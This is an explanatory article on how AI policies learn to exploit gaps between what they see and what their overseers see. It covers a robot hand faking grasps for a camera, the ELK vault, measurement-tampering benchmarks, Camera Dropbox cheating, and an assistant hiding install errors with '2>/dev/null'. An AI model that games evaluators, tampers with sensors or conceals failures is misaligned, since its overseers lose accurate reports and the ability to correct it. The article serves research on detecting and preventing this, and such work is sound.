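# When a policy acts on one view of the world and is judged through another

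## What the policy sees and what its overseer sees

In machine learning, a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. It takes in information about a situation and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. The action might be turning a car's steering wheel two degrees, closing a robot's gripper or writing the next word of a chatbot's reply. Today the rule is usually a large neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and *training* means adjusting those numbers until the policy chooses good actions.

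The *state* is the full set of facts about the situation, including where every object is, what every file on a computer contains, and who is standing behind a parked van. A policy rarely receives all of it. It receives an *observation*, such as a camera image or the last few lines of a terminal. Observations leave things out, so two different states can produce the same observation. Since the 1960s, engineers have modeled this mathematically with what is now called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a hidden state changes step by step in response to actions and the decision-maker gets only observations of it.

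The two main ways to train a policy are by reward and by imitation. In training by reward, or *reinforcement learning*, the policy tries things out and receives numerical scores called *rewards*, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The sum of the rewards over an attempt is its *return*. A programmer can write the reward as a formula, or people can give the scores themselves. Because people are slow, developers often train a *reward model*, a second network that predicts the scores people would give. Training by *imitation* uses no scores. A teacher, which may be a person or another policy, supplies the action to take in each situation, and the student learns to copy it. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) explain in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that the student benefits from guidance at every step and depends less on succeeding by chance.

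Both methods need an *overseer* to score, label or approve the policy's behaviour. The overseer can be a person, a reward model, a teacher or an automatic test. It also works from an observation of the state, often a different one from the policy's.

### Two views of one state

The *policy's view*, f(s), is the information about the state *s* on which the policy's actions depend. The *overseer's view*, O(s), is the information on which the overseer's judgement depends. The state can include the past, so a view may be a whole video or log. Neither view has to include everything in the other. Weihs and colleagues set up imitation with two such views, using one "filtration function" for the student and another for the teacher. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a policy that receives the whole state while the person giving feedback receives only O(s).

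Views can also differ between training and use. A simulator can provide information during training that no sensor will supply later, called *privileged information*. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) uses a formal version of this idea, the "informed POMDP", a POMDP with extra information available only during training.

Two different states s and s′ are *look-alike states* for the overseer if O(s) = O(s′). The overseer's score depends only on its view, so it is some function g(O(s)), and look-alike states must get the same score whatever g is. A wiser judge or a bigger network does not help, because the view lacks the information needed to distinguish the states.

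A robot tries to pick an item out of a bin, and an overseer scores each attempt from one photograph taken at the end. An attempt is worth 1 if the robot holds the item and 0 otherwise.

| Item | Camera's line of sight | Photograph | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| held | clear | gripper closed around the item | 1 | 1 |
| not held | clear | empty gripper | 0 | 0 |
| held | blocked | back of the robot's arm | 1 | p |
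| not held | blocked | back of the robot's arm | 0 | p |

The last two rows share a photograph, so they get the same score, p. An overseer who believes that seven in ten such photographs hide a successful grasp might choose 0.7. That score is too low if the grasp succeeded and too high if it failed, and the overseer can't tell which happened from the photograph. The score may still have been right on average when the overseer formed the belief. But that belief was based on past attempts, and training changes the policy's attempts, so the proportion that succeed may no longer be seven in ten.

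An experiment in *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) used look-alike states made on purpose. The experimenters built 800 pairs of situations in real Android apps. Within a pair the screen and the next tap were identical, but a hidden fact differed, such as the contents of the clipboard, and so the correct next screen differed too. Two models whose job was to predict the next screen got both halves right in 0% of pairs. With the hidden fact added to their input, they got 84% to 100% of pairs right, depending on the kind of fact. The zero follows more or less from the construction. The second figure is the informative one, since it shows that the models had the ability and lacked the information. (Work on reinforcement learning in the early 1990s already had a name for the problem, "perceptual aliasing".)

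Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, ran a comparable test on overseers. They kept the judging model and the definition of harm fixed and varied only whether the judge saw the record of what a software agent did and said or the files and settings it left behind. In two environments, the judge that saw the record caught 53% of confirmed harms, while raising an alarm whenever either judge did caught 94%. In the record, stealing a file could look like routine work if the agent sent the file to an unusual folder. In a third environment, the judge that saw the record did slightly better than the one that saw the resulting state, 67% against 64%, partly because an agent can go along with a malicious instruction without changing anything on the computer.

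The policy also has states that look alike to it. If f(s) = f(s′), it must behave the same way in both. *Global Coherence* (2026) gives a short proof that a policy can be right in all of its look-alike states only if some single action is right in all of them. Suppose a robot's sensors cannot distinguish a held item from a dropped one. Opening the gripper over the shipping box is right only if the robot is holding the item, but going back for another look is acceptable either way. A policy can therefore lack a fact and still act well if a cautious action like this exists. A policy trained to copy a teacher who has the missing fact does not reliably learn the cautious action, because it tends towards an average of what the teacher does across the look-alike states.

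### When look-alike states do harm

Most look-alike states do no harm. For example, the photograph of the gripper also doesn't show which way the item's barcode faces, but that doesn't matter. Look-alike states cause harm only when they differ in value and something in training favours the worse one.

Under the second condition, the scores are tied, and training usually settles on the easier behavior. Suppose the robot can attempt an honest grasp in plain sight, which works 60% of the time, so its average score and average true value are both 0.6. It can also hold its arm in front of the camera and grasp nothing, for a score of p = 0.7 and a true value of 0. Training by reward then favors blocking the camera. If the overseer had been more suspicious and set p at 0.5, training would have favored the honest grasp.

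*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) states the general rule in terms of a policy's evaluation error, which is its average score minus its average *true return* (the value of what actually happened). A worse policy can score best only if its evaluation error exceeds a better policy's by enough to offset its lower true return. In the example, the robot's true return falls by 0.6 while its evaluation error rises by 0.7.

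The bad outcome can also spread without outscoring success. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies on scores from vision models and found that an outcome becomes more frequent when it outscores the outcomes it can replace. Their explanation assumes a common form of training that penalises drift from the starting policy. In the ideal case, this training multiplies each outcome's starting probability by e^(score/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

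Suppose the bin-picking robot starts with 20% visible successes, 70% visible failures and 10% attempts that end with the camera blocked and the gripper empty. Applying the rule with p = 0.7 and β = 1 raises visible successes to 38% and blocked, empty attempts to 14%, while visible failures fall. An engineer watching the success rate would see only the improvement. With β = 0.1, successes reach 98% and the blocked attempts shrink to 2%, but only if the robot can succeed that often, which is usually the difficulty in practice.

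What happens when the score gives no preference at all? Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work this out for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a language model earns 1 if an automatic checker accepts its answer and 0 otherwise. Some accepted answers are wrong: code can pass the available tests and fail on inputs that the tests omit. The training objective contains only the total probability of acceptance, so it is indifferent to how that total divides between correct answers and accepted errors. The division moves anyway. Let *g*, *h* and *n* be the directions in which to change the model's parameters to make correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers more likely (formally, the gradients of their log-probabilities), and let *q* be the current share of errors among accepted answers. That share grows exactly when

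(h − g)·(g − n) + q‖h − g‖² > 0.

The second term is never negative, and it increases with q when the directions are fixed. Errors the model already produces earn reward, which makes them more common. The first term can have either sign. It is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. If it is negative enough, the errors become less common, so a tie can break towards either correct answers or accepted errors. The result assumes smooth, noise-free training and a checker that never rejects a correct answer.

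Closer study of the training logs would not expose these errors. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two worlds with the same checker, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. The checker gives the same verdicts in both, so training runs the same way and leaves the same kinds of logs, and any alarm based on the logs goes off equally often in each. Useful evidence has to come from outside the checker's view, and they get it from audits, which reveal whether particular accepted answers are correct.

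More accurate overseers seem to produce better policies. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, trained the same phone-operating agent with four different sources of reward. When the reward came from a program that inspected the device's state, the agent reached 54.6% success on a set of easy tasks. With three language-model judges working from screenshots, it reached 45.4%, 42.6% and 39.9%, and the most accurate judge produced the best of these three agents. The comparison somewhat favors the program, because the same program also graded the finished agents.

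None of this requires an intention to deceive. The bin-picking policy need not represent the camera. Random variation sometimes puts the arm in front of the lens, the overseer gives a high score, and the algorithm makes that movement more likely. Something close to this happened with a simulated robot hand that people judged from video. Lang and colleagues use the word "deceptive", but they define it by the effect on the human's estimate of performance, and they distinguish their approach from research that includes intention in the definition. Some systems may also model their overseers and plan around them. That would be another way to meet the second condition, and the overseer's score would not reveal it either.

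### Where the fact gets lost

An overseer can miss a fact for three reasons. The sensor may not have recorded it, the overseer may not have read the recording, or the overseer may have read it but lacked the concept needed to understand what it shows.

Wang and colleagues found errors of each kind when they asked language-model judges whether a phone agent had finished its task. With GPT-5-mini as the underlying model, there were 48 cases that at least four of five judging methods got wrong, and 30 of these were successes that the judges had marked as failures. In seven of the 30, no screenshot showed the completed change. In twelve, the proof was in an earlier screenshot, but the judges had relied on the last one. In nine, the judges did not recognise a valid form of success. A judge can also miss a fact in these ways when it accepts a failure as a success.

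The remedy depends on where the information was lost. If the sensor missed the fact, someone can add a sensor or inspect the state directly. If the judge did not read it, more evidence may help little. Setia and colleagues gave one judge both the agent's record and tools to inspect what the agent had left behind. In their desktop environment, that judge made about half as many tool calls as a judge with only the tools, 12.6 per case against 24.1. Overall, it also missed more harms. The screen-predicting models in *The GUI Is Not the State* had similar trouble. Given the complete history of earlier screens and actions, they got between 0% and 51% of pairs right, far fewer than when the hidden fact was stated.

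A missing concept is the hardest of these losses to repair. In a mild case, a person doesn't recognise an unusual confirmation screen, and a few examples might fix that. In a severe case, a system's internal picture of the world contains distinctions that its human overseer has no concepts for, so the person could not work out what had happened even with complete access to the data. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is about the severe case. Its central problem is how to translate what an AI represents about the world into concepts a person already has.

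The policy's view and its overseer's view can differ in four kinds of setup. The overseer may see less than the policy, as when people judge a robot from video or a software assistant from its log. A teacher may see more than its student. For example, a driving expert may know the positions of cars hidden behind walls, and a language model may have read the answer before it teaches. The overseer may check the policy in a substitute for the real world, such as a physics simulator or a generated video, that lacks parts of the real one. Or the overseer may inspect an intermediate product, such as a written explanation, without knowing how much the policy's actions depend on it.

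## Tasks judged by camera: a simulated robot hand and an imagined vault

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots without writing a reward formula. People repeatedly picked the better of two short video clips, and a reward model learned from their choices. The method worked well on most of the robot tasks, but on one task a simulated hand learned to look as if it were grasping an object when it was not.

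### Learning a reward from pairs of clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues describe three processes that run at the same time. The policy acts in a simulator, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to increase the reward that a reward model predicts. People compare one- to two-second clips of the policy's recent attempts, and can prefer one clip, call a tie or decline to compare. Training fits the reward model to the choices people have made so far.

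To fit a choice, add up the predicted reward over each clip to get totals R₁ and R₂. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is then

e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)).

The researchers also assume that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes no matter how different the clips are.

Suppose people prefer a clip of a grasp to a clip of an empty hand 90% of the time. Random answers account for 5 of those 90 percentage points, leaving the formula to account for the other 85 out of a possible 90. The odds are therefore 85 to 5, or 17 to 1, and the reward model fits best when it scores the grasp ln 17, or about 2.8, above the empty hand. If people cannot distinguish a real grasp from a clip in which the hand only seems to grasp, they pick each half the time. The reward model then fits best when it gives both the same score, so the false grasp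 also scores about 2.8 above the empty hand.

For most tasks, people could see what mattered. On eight simulated robotics tasks with a known reward formula, training on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as training on the formula. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

As a safeguard, the method also has people compare new clips throughout training, because a reward model that has seen only early behaviour can go badly wrong later. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start, policies playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring, which led to extremely long rallies. Fresh comparisons bring the reward model back into line with people's judgement, but they don't help when that judgement is mistaken.

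According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy placed the simulated robot hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the single viewpoint, and add that the policy never learned the fine motor skills needed to handle objects. Holding a hand in front of a lens is also much easier than picking something up, which can be enough for a policy to learn it instead when both score the same.

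Giving the reward model more information would probably not have helped. In the published method, its input is the policy's observations and actions rather than the video. If the grasping task worked the same way, the reward model may have had the positions of the hand and the object, and could have computed the gap between them. But it was trained to match the choices of people who could not see the gap.

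OpenAI describes the episode in a few sentences and an animation. It does not report how often the policy did this, how many comparisons people had made by then, or how often the hand succeeded before and after the repair. The case is good evidence that honest human feedback can produce such a policy, but it does not show how often this happens.

### What one camera leaves out

The usual simple model of a camera is a box with a pinhole. Light enters through the hole and lands on a flat sensor at a distance f behind it. By similar triangles, a point that is X to the side of the camera's axis and Z in front of the hole lands at

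x = fX / Z

from the centre of the picture (ignoring that the picture is upside down). Only the ratio of X to Z matters, so a point twice as far to the side and twice as far away lands on the same spot.

Take f = 20 mm, and compare two arrangements of a robot hand and a ball.

| | Real grasp | False grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Fingertips | 2 cm either side of the axis, 80 cm away | 2 cm either side of the axis, 80 cm away |
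| Ball | 4 cm wide, 80 cm away | 6 cm wide, 120 cm away |
| Fingertips in the picture | 0.5 mm either side of centre | 0.5 mm either side of centre |
| Edges of the ball in the picture | 0.5 mm either side of centre | 0.5 mm either side of centre |
| Distance of the ball behind the hand | 0 cm | 40 cm |

The outlines match exactly, so these are look-alike states unless shading or shadows give them away.

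An experiment may well use a single size of ball, in which case the hand's apparent size is a clue to whether it has reached the ball. Suppose the ball is 4 cm wide and 80 cm from the camera, and the hand stops 5 cm short of it. The hand misses by more than the width of the ball, yet it looks only about 7% larger than it would in a real grasp (80 divided by 75). To notice, a person would have to know how large the hand should look, and the people who made most of the comparisons in the 2017 experiments spent three to five seconds on each pair. A clip of the hand trying to lift the ball would show whether the grasp was real, because the ball would stay behind if the hand wasn't holding it.

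To address this, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth more easily. Lines on a table, for example, help because each has a fixed place in the room. If the same camera looks out level from 40 cm above the table, a line 80 cm away appears 10 mm below the horizon in the picture, and one 75 cm away appears 10.7 mm below it. A person who can see which line the ball rests on can tell how far away the ball is.

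The repair left the learning algorithm alone and changed only the overseer's view, so that real and false grasps no longer looked alike. Somebody first had to notice the problem. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on a different kind of repair, calls this approach "patching" and points out that it works only when the overseer can detect the bad behaviour.

### Would more cameras settle it?

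More cameras would probably help with the hand. One camera fixes a line on which a point must lie, and a second fixes another line that crosses the first at the point. A camera at the side would clearly show the 5 cm gap.

If people can still see the original view, adding a camera can help them distinguish states that looked the same before, and it never makes more states look the same. Some may remain indistinguishable. For example, two cameras can both show the fingers touching the ball without showing whether the grip is firm enough to lift it. The policy's actions can also affect what the cameras record. If it can earn reward by blocking the lens of a single camera, it can do the same with two cameras by blocking both. Each extra camera makes this trick harder to find by chance, but a more capable system can find harder tricks.

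Someone also has to be able to interpret the new sensor's data. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the example of a drone that streams its camera picture and LiDAR data (distance measurements from a laser) to a person. The person and the drone's AI receive the same data, but the person can't interpret the LiDAR data, so the AI may have a much better idea of the shapes around the drone.

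In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) think it sensible to set up many independent sensors but unwise to rely on them, because sensors that are good enough for one system may fail against a more sophisticated one. They also consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect something from the system that guards it. The report is built around an imaginary case of this kind. In ARC's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the problem remains even though the imaginary guard has a collection of cameras.

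### The vault and the two reporters

The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. People can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to work all the machinery, so an AI does it. The core of the AI is a *predictor*, which takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and outputs the video that the camera would show next. The AI tests many sequences with the predictor. People rate some of the predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI carries out the sequence with the best predicted rating.

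The policy here is the search together with the predictor, and its view includes whatever the predictor has inferred about the room. Human raters see the predicted video and can also look at the actions, but they cannot follow a complicated plan. A plan that keeps the diamond safe gets the same rating as one that swaps it for a fake or tampers with the camera, as long as both videos end with what looks like the diamond on its pedestal.

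Unlike the simulated hand, the vault offers a way to find out. Suppose a plan will let a thief tamper with the camera, and the predictor correctly forecasts the resulting video. Something in the predictor's computation must then reflect the tampering, or the forecast would have been wrong. This is roughly what Christiano, Cotra and Xu mean by saying the predictor "knows" about the tampering. They therefore imagine attaching a *reporter*, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

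The obvious way to train a reporter is on easy cases. For instance, a weak AI could run the vault, and the people watching would easily spot any tampering it tried. They would label each case, and the reporter would learn to match their labels. It might then answer honestly in cases too hard for people to label.

This training could produce two very different reporters. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. The predictor might track what is at every position in space, while people think in categories such as "inside the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The direct translator finds the diamond's position and gives the matching category. A *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions, and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

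| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | empty pedestal | no | no |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture undetectably | diamond | no | yes |

### Why labels cannot separate them

H(v, a) is the answer a person gives after seeing the video v and the actions a. Every label in the training data is a value of H. The human simulator computes H, so it matches every label. The direct translator matches every true label, as long as the predictor has the facts right. If people label only cases they are sure of and make no mistakes, both reporters have zero error, and we cannot use the data to choose between them.

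Labeling mistakes make the problem worse. If 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong, training penalizes the direct translator for 100 errors and the human simulator for none. The robot hand's reward model had the same problem, because it could best fit people's choices by scoring what they believed they saw.

The training data does not distinguish between the reporters, so the outcome depends on which one the training process finds more easily. Christiano, Cotra and Xu see some reason to hope for a direct translator, because the predictor already has a model of the room, and putting that model into words may be the most natural way to answer questions. But they could not find an argument that this will happen. They searched for one by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" tries to describe any consistent world in which it fails.

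One of the builder's proposals is to let a trusted person run the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, but an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. The operator's label then counts against a reporter that copies the observer. But the labels don't rule out another bad reporter, which simulates an ideally careful person who checks all hundred. This reporter agrees with the operator every time the direct translator does, but it misses an attack that relies on physics no person understands, such as an obscure effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory.

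The builder can reply that AI assistants should teach people the physics. This helps, but the assistants might need far more computing power than the vault's AI did, because learning to predict something can take less computation than learning to explain it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu want a method that adds only a little to the computation needed for training. People could also try to adopt the best predictive model of the world without working through the science. In the worst case, nothing in that model corresponds to "diamond", and people can use it to label only the video.

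Other proposals keep the same labels but add a preference for one kind of reporter. One idea in Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters whose answers vary more. When the video shows a diamond on its pedestal, the human simulator always answers that the diamond is there, while the direct translator sometimes answers that it isn't. The breaker's counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a possible world that fits the video, so its answers vary but reveal nothing about what actually happened.

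The breaker needs only one conceivable failure to win, so these counterexamples can show that a strategy comes without a guarantee, but not that a human simulator is likely. A 2026 theorem has the same limit. Friedl and colleagues proved that no training strategy based on feedback and depending only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct during training. A strategy that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce one that simulates the evaluation. The theorem does not rule out strategies that usually work, or strategies that examine the inside of the model.

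### A vault made of code

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents small versions of the problem in which the experimenters know the truth. In one, the vault is a Python list that starts out holding an object called Diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" then act on the list through lines of code. Three measurements stand in for the cameras: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

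In one example, the protector puts a rock as hard as a diamond into the vault. It also rewrites the vault's code so that the measured shine always matches a diamond's and the description always mentions a diamond. The robber takes the diamond, but all three measurements are positive.

The training data contain 5,000 trusted examples, in which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Among the untrusted examples, 40% are real positives, with the diamond in place and every measurement positive, and 10% are fake positives like the one above, but no label distinguishes the two. A language model first learns to predict the measurements. Various methods are then used to extract from it a score meant to rank real positives above fake ones. The quality of the ranking is measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

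On the diamond data, four methods beat the simple baselines, though the paper's text and its summary table differ on how close they came to a model trained on the true answers. Another dataset has stories about an AI with a profit target, and in some of them the AI deceives its auditors, for example with a counterfeit bank website. On these stories, *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, did worse than chance when the researchers trained them on the trusted examples. They ranked the fakes above the real successes. This is the risk described in the vault argument, that training on easy cases can produce the wrong behavior on hard ones.

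The best method on the stories used disagreement between the measurements. If one measurement shows success and another shows failure, something like tampering has probably happened, and a probe can learn what that looks like inside the model. This is another reason to have several cameras, since tampering that fools two out of three leaves evidence that may help to catch tampering that fools all three. But the method requires some tampering attempts to fail halfway, and two of the four datasets had no strong evidence of that kind. The researchers also planted the tampering themselves, so no policy had learned it to earn reward.

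### Camera Dropbox

Farquhar and colleagues let the policy discover the tampering in a small game called Camera Dropbox. The game is played on a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. The policy is meant to push one box into the hole. A camera at the right-hand end of the bottom row watches the hole, and the attempt ends when the camera sees a box go in. Each box pushed in earns 1 point, each step subtracts 0.01, and an attempt lasts at most 50 steps. A policy can cheat by blocking the camera's view with one box, pushing the other in unseen, and then pushing in the first as well.

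Suppose the honest route takes 8 steps and the trick takes 20. The honest policy then scores 0.92 and the cheating policy scores 1.80. The designers' own measure of success gives 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for each further box, so the true returns are 0.92 and −0.20. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the data Farquhar and colleagues released, the policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of attempts and did the intended task in 7.7%.

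Farquhar and colleagues propose a fix that leaves the camera as it is. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for the rewards that follow from it, so blocking the camera gets credit for the second box. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), credits an action only with its immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. Blocking the camera brings no immediate reward, and an overseer who wants one box in the hole sees no use in it. Trained this way, the policy cheated in 0.0% of attempts and did the intended thing in 99.9%. MONA also stopped the cheating in a policy that started out cheating every time.

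MONA probably would not have stopped the simulated hand from faking grasps. It removes the incentive for tricks whose reward comes from a later step, but Farquhar and colleagues are clear that it does nothing about tricks that work in one step. Blocking the camera in the grid earns reward only when the second box goes in, whereas a false grasp earns reward as soon as a person sees it. A person who mistakes the false grasp for a real one will also approve of the movement that leads to it.

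MONA also needs an overseer with good foresight. In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a computed ideal policy. When Heath replaced it with a learned estimate, the best run showed no cheating, but the policy behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That may mostly reflect too little training, since the run had 1,536 training steps and the original had about a million. The overseer also can't wait for the results before giving approval. In a separate test with loan applications, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the results after a second, fixed model finished the job, and the cheating came back.

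### Reading what a model does not report

The vault argument assumes that a model can have knowledge that its answers leave out. Recent experiments have found such knowledge in language models, though they used hidden facts and altered text rather than faulty cameras.

The closest case to a misreporting sensor is in *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), where the experimenters changed a model's answer while the model was still writing it. *Surprisal* rose after the change in all 19 models, meaning they gave the text a lower probability, yet almost none reported any tampering. When a model mentioned something odd, it blamed a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. The rise in surprisal shows that the text was unexpected, but not that the models represented the reason.

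Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, reads a model's internal states to find which of several candidate answers it recognises as correct. Recognition stayed between 0.85 and 0.93 across several ways of making models hide their knowledge. After training that removed the knowledge, it fell to the level for a question whose answer the model had never known. The method can therefore distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge.

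A capable model may also represent what people would call correct, and a probe might be reading that. The two usually coincide when the experimenters know the right answers. A 2023 experiment, summarised in *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), partly separates them. Researchers trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes in the middle layers often still found the right answer when the model gave the wrong one.

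Methods that don't look inside the model sometimes work better. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. Writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting it continue was the most effective way to reveal the fact. The secret in such tests is usually planted by the experimenters. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) mentions a proposal to study censored language models instead, because they withhold real knowledge.

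Another approach accepts that a model may learn to simulate its evaluator, and tells it which evaluator to simulate. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attach a description of the evaluator to each training example, and describe a better evaluator when the model is in use. In one test, a model had to judge whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. If the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for pointing it out and *s* for agreeing. The value of *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the description conveyed it to the model. The researchers then described an evaluator with *s* = 0, which had not appeared in training. The model agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions, although three of the nine training runs showed no real improvement.

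The vault is harder than this test because none of its labelled cases favours the direct translator over the best human simulator. In this test, the honest answer earned more whenever *s* was below 1, so the training data included cases that favoured honesty over pleasing the user.

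## A software assistant judged by its log

An AI assistant installs software by running commands, which print messages to a log. The person who judges the work often reads only that log. Some commands print more than others, so the assistant's choice of commands also affects what the person sees, just as the simulated hand's movement in front of its camera did.

Lang and colleagues analyse this case mathematically. Their policy sees the full state of the computer, while a person compares pairs of attempts by reading the two logs. Call an attempt *s*, its log O(s) and its true return G(s). Different attempts can leave the same log, so the person has a *belief*, B(s′ | o), which is the probability they give to each possible attempt s′ after reading the log o. The *believed return* of an attempt is the return that the person expects after reading its log:

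G_obs(s) = the sum over all s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′).

In the model, people choose between logs by roughly the same formula as in the 2017 robot experiments, with believed returns in place of the totals R₁ and R₂. A standard reward model treats these choices as judgements of what really happened. Given enough comparisons, it learns the believed return, plus a constant that makes no difference. Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy with the highest average believed return, J_obs, although the person wants the highest average true return, J.

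### When hiding an error pays

In the first example, the assistant installs the drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on the card. The drivers are worth 1 and CUDA is worth 10, but a failed attempt at CUDA is worth −5. The assistant can also add "2>/dev/null" to the command, which discards error messages. A successful installation then looks the same as usual in the log, but a failed one doesn't appear at all. To the person, a hidden failure is worth *r* less than an open one.

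If the log ends after the drivers, either the assistant stopped there or it tried CUDA, failed and hid the failure. Let *h* be the person's suspicion, the probability they give to the hidden failure. The believed return of this log is

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (1 − 5 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r).

An open failure has a believed return of 1 − 5 = −4. The two ways of installing CUDA differ only when the installation fails, so hiding errors scores better exactly when 1 − h(5 + r) is greater than −4, which means

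h < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. A person who is 80% sure that the assistant has hidden a failure still scores it higher than an assistant that admits one, because a probable failure is better than a certain one. If the person objects more strongly to hiding, less suspicion is enough to deter it. The threshold falls to 50% for r = 5 and 25% for r = 15.

Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time, r = 1 and h = 0.5.

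| After installing the drivers | Average true return | Average believed return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training picks the last policy, which is worse than the honest attempt but looks better.

More suspicion would fix this case, but it causes a different problem when CUDA is unlikely to install. If the chance of success is below one in three, the assistant should stop after the drivers. Suppose the chance is 10% and the person's suspicion is 90%. Stopping has a true return of 1, but it leaves the suspicious log, so its believed return is 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. An open attempt at CUDA has an average true return of −2.5, and its believed return is the same because the person can see exactly what happened. Training therefore leads the assistant to attempt the installation, even though it fails 90%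 of the time.

Here, training does not favor stopping at any level of suspicion. An attempt with hidden errors leaves either the same log as stopping or a log that shows a success, so its average believed return is always higher than that of stopping.

### When the assistant proves too much

In the second example, unlike the first, silence can mean success. The assistant installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical computing. The normal command prints only errors, so a successful installation leaves the same log as no attempt. With the "--verbose" option, a successful installation prints a long record that the person would rather not see.

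NumPy is worth 5, a failed attempt costs 1, and the long record costs *r*. Let *t* be the person's trust, the probability they give to a successful installation when the log is silent, and let *p* be the real chance of success. Counting from the point where Python is in place, the believed returns are:

- 5t for stopping,
- 5pt − (1 − p) for a quiet installation,
- p(5 − r) − (1 − p) for a verbose one.

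With p = 0.5 and r = 1, stopping and the verbose installation score the same at t = 0.3. The table shows one person with t below 0.3 and one with t above it.

| After installing Python | True return | Believed return, t = 0.9 | Believed return, t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install NumPy quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install NumPy with the long record | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

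The trusting person gets an assistant that does nothing and is credited with success, while the sceptical person gets one that installs NumPy but also prints pages of unwanted output. Neither gets the quiet installation, which is the best of the three. A quiet installation produces the same log as doing nothing when it succeeds and prints an error when it fails, so anyone who prefers a silent log to an error message will score doing nothing higher.

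### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define each of these failures exactly. The *overestimation error* of an attempt is the amount by which its believed return exceeds its true return, or zero if it does not. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which its believed return falls below its true return, or zero if it does not. We write E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) for the averages of these errors under a policy π, and we compare π with a reference policy, here the best policy by true return.

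- *Deceptive inflation*: π has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy and a higher J_obs.
- *Overjustification*: π has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy and a lower J.

Hiding the CUDA errors is deceptive inflation, since it raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 1.5. The open attempt that usually fails is overjustification. It cuts the underestimation error from 5.4 to 0 but lowers the true return from 1 to −2.5. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

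Skipping NumPy for the trusting person meets both definitions. It causes overestimation and removes the small underestimation error of the quiet installation. The name "overjustification" fits poorly when the assistant does nothing, but the definition concerns only estimates and returns.

Their main theorem says that at least one of the two failures must appear under these conditions:

1. Each attempt always produces the same log (the observations are deterministic).
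2. Training finds a policy π with the highest possible J_obs.
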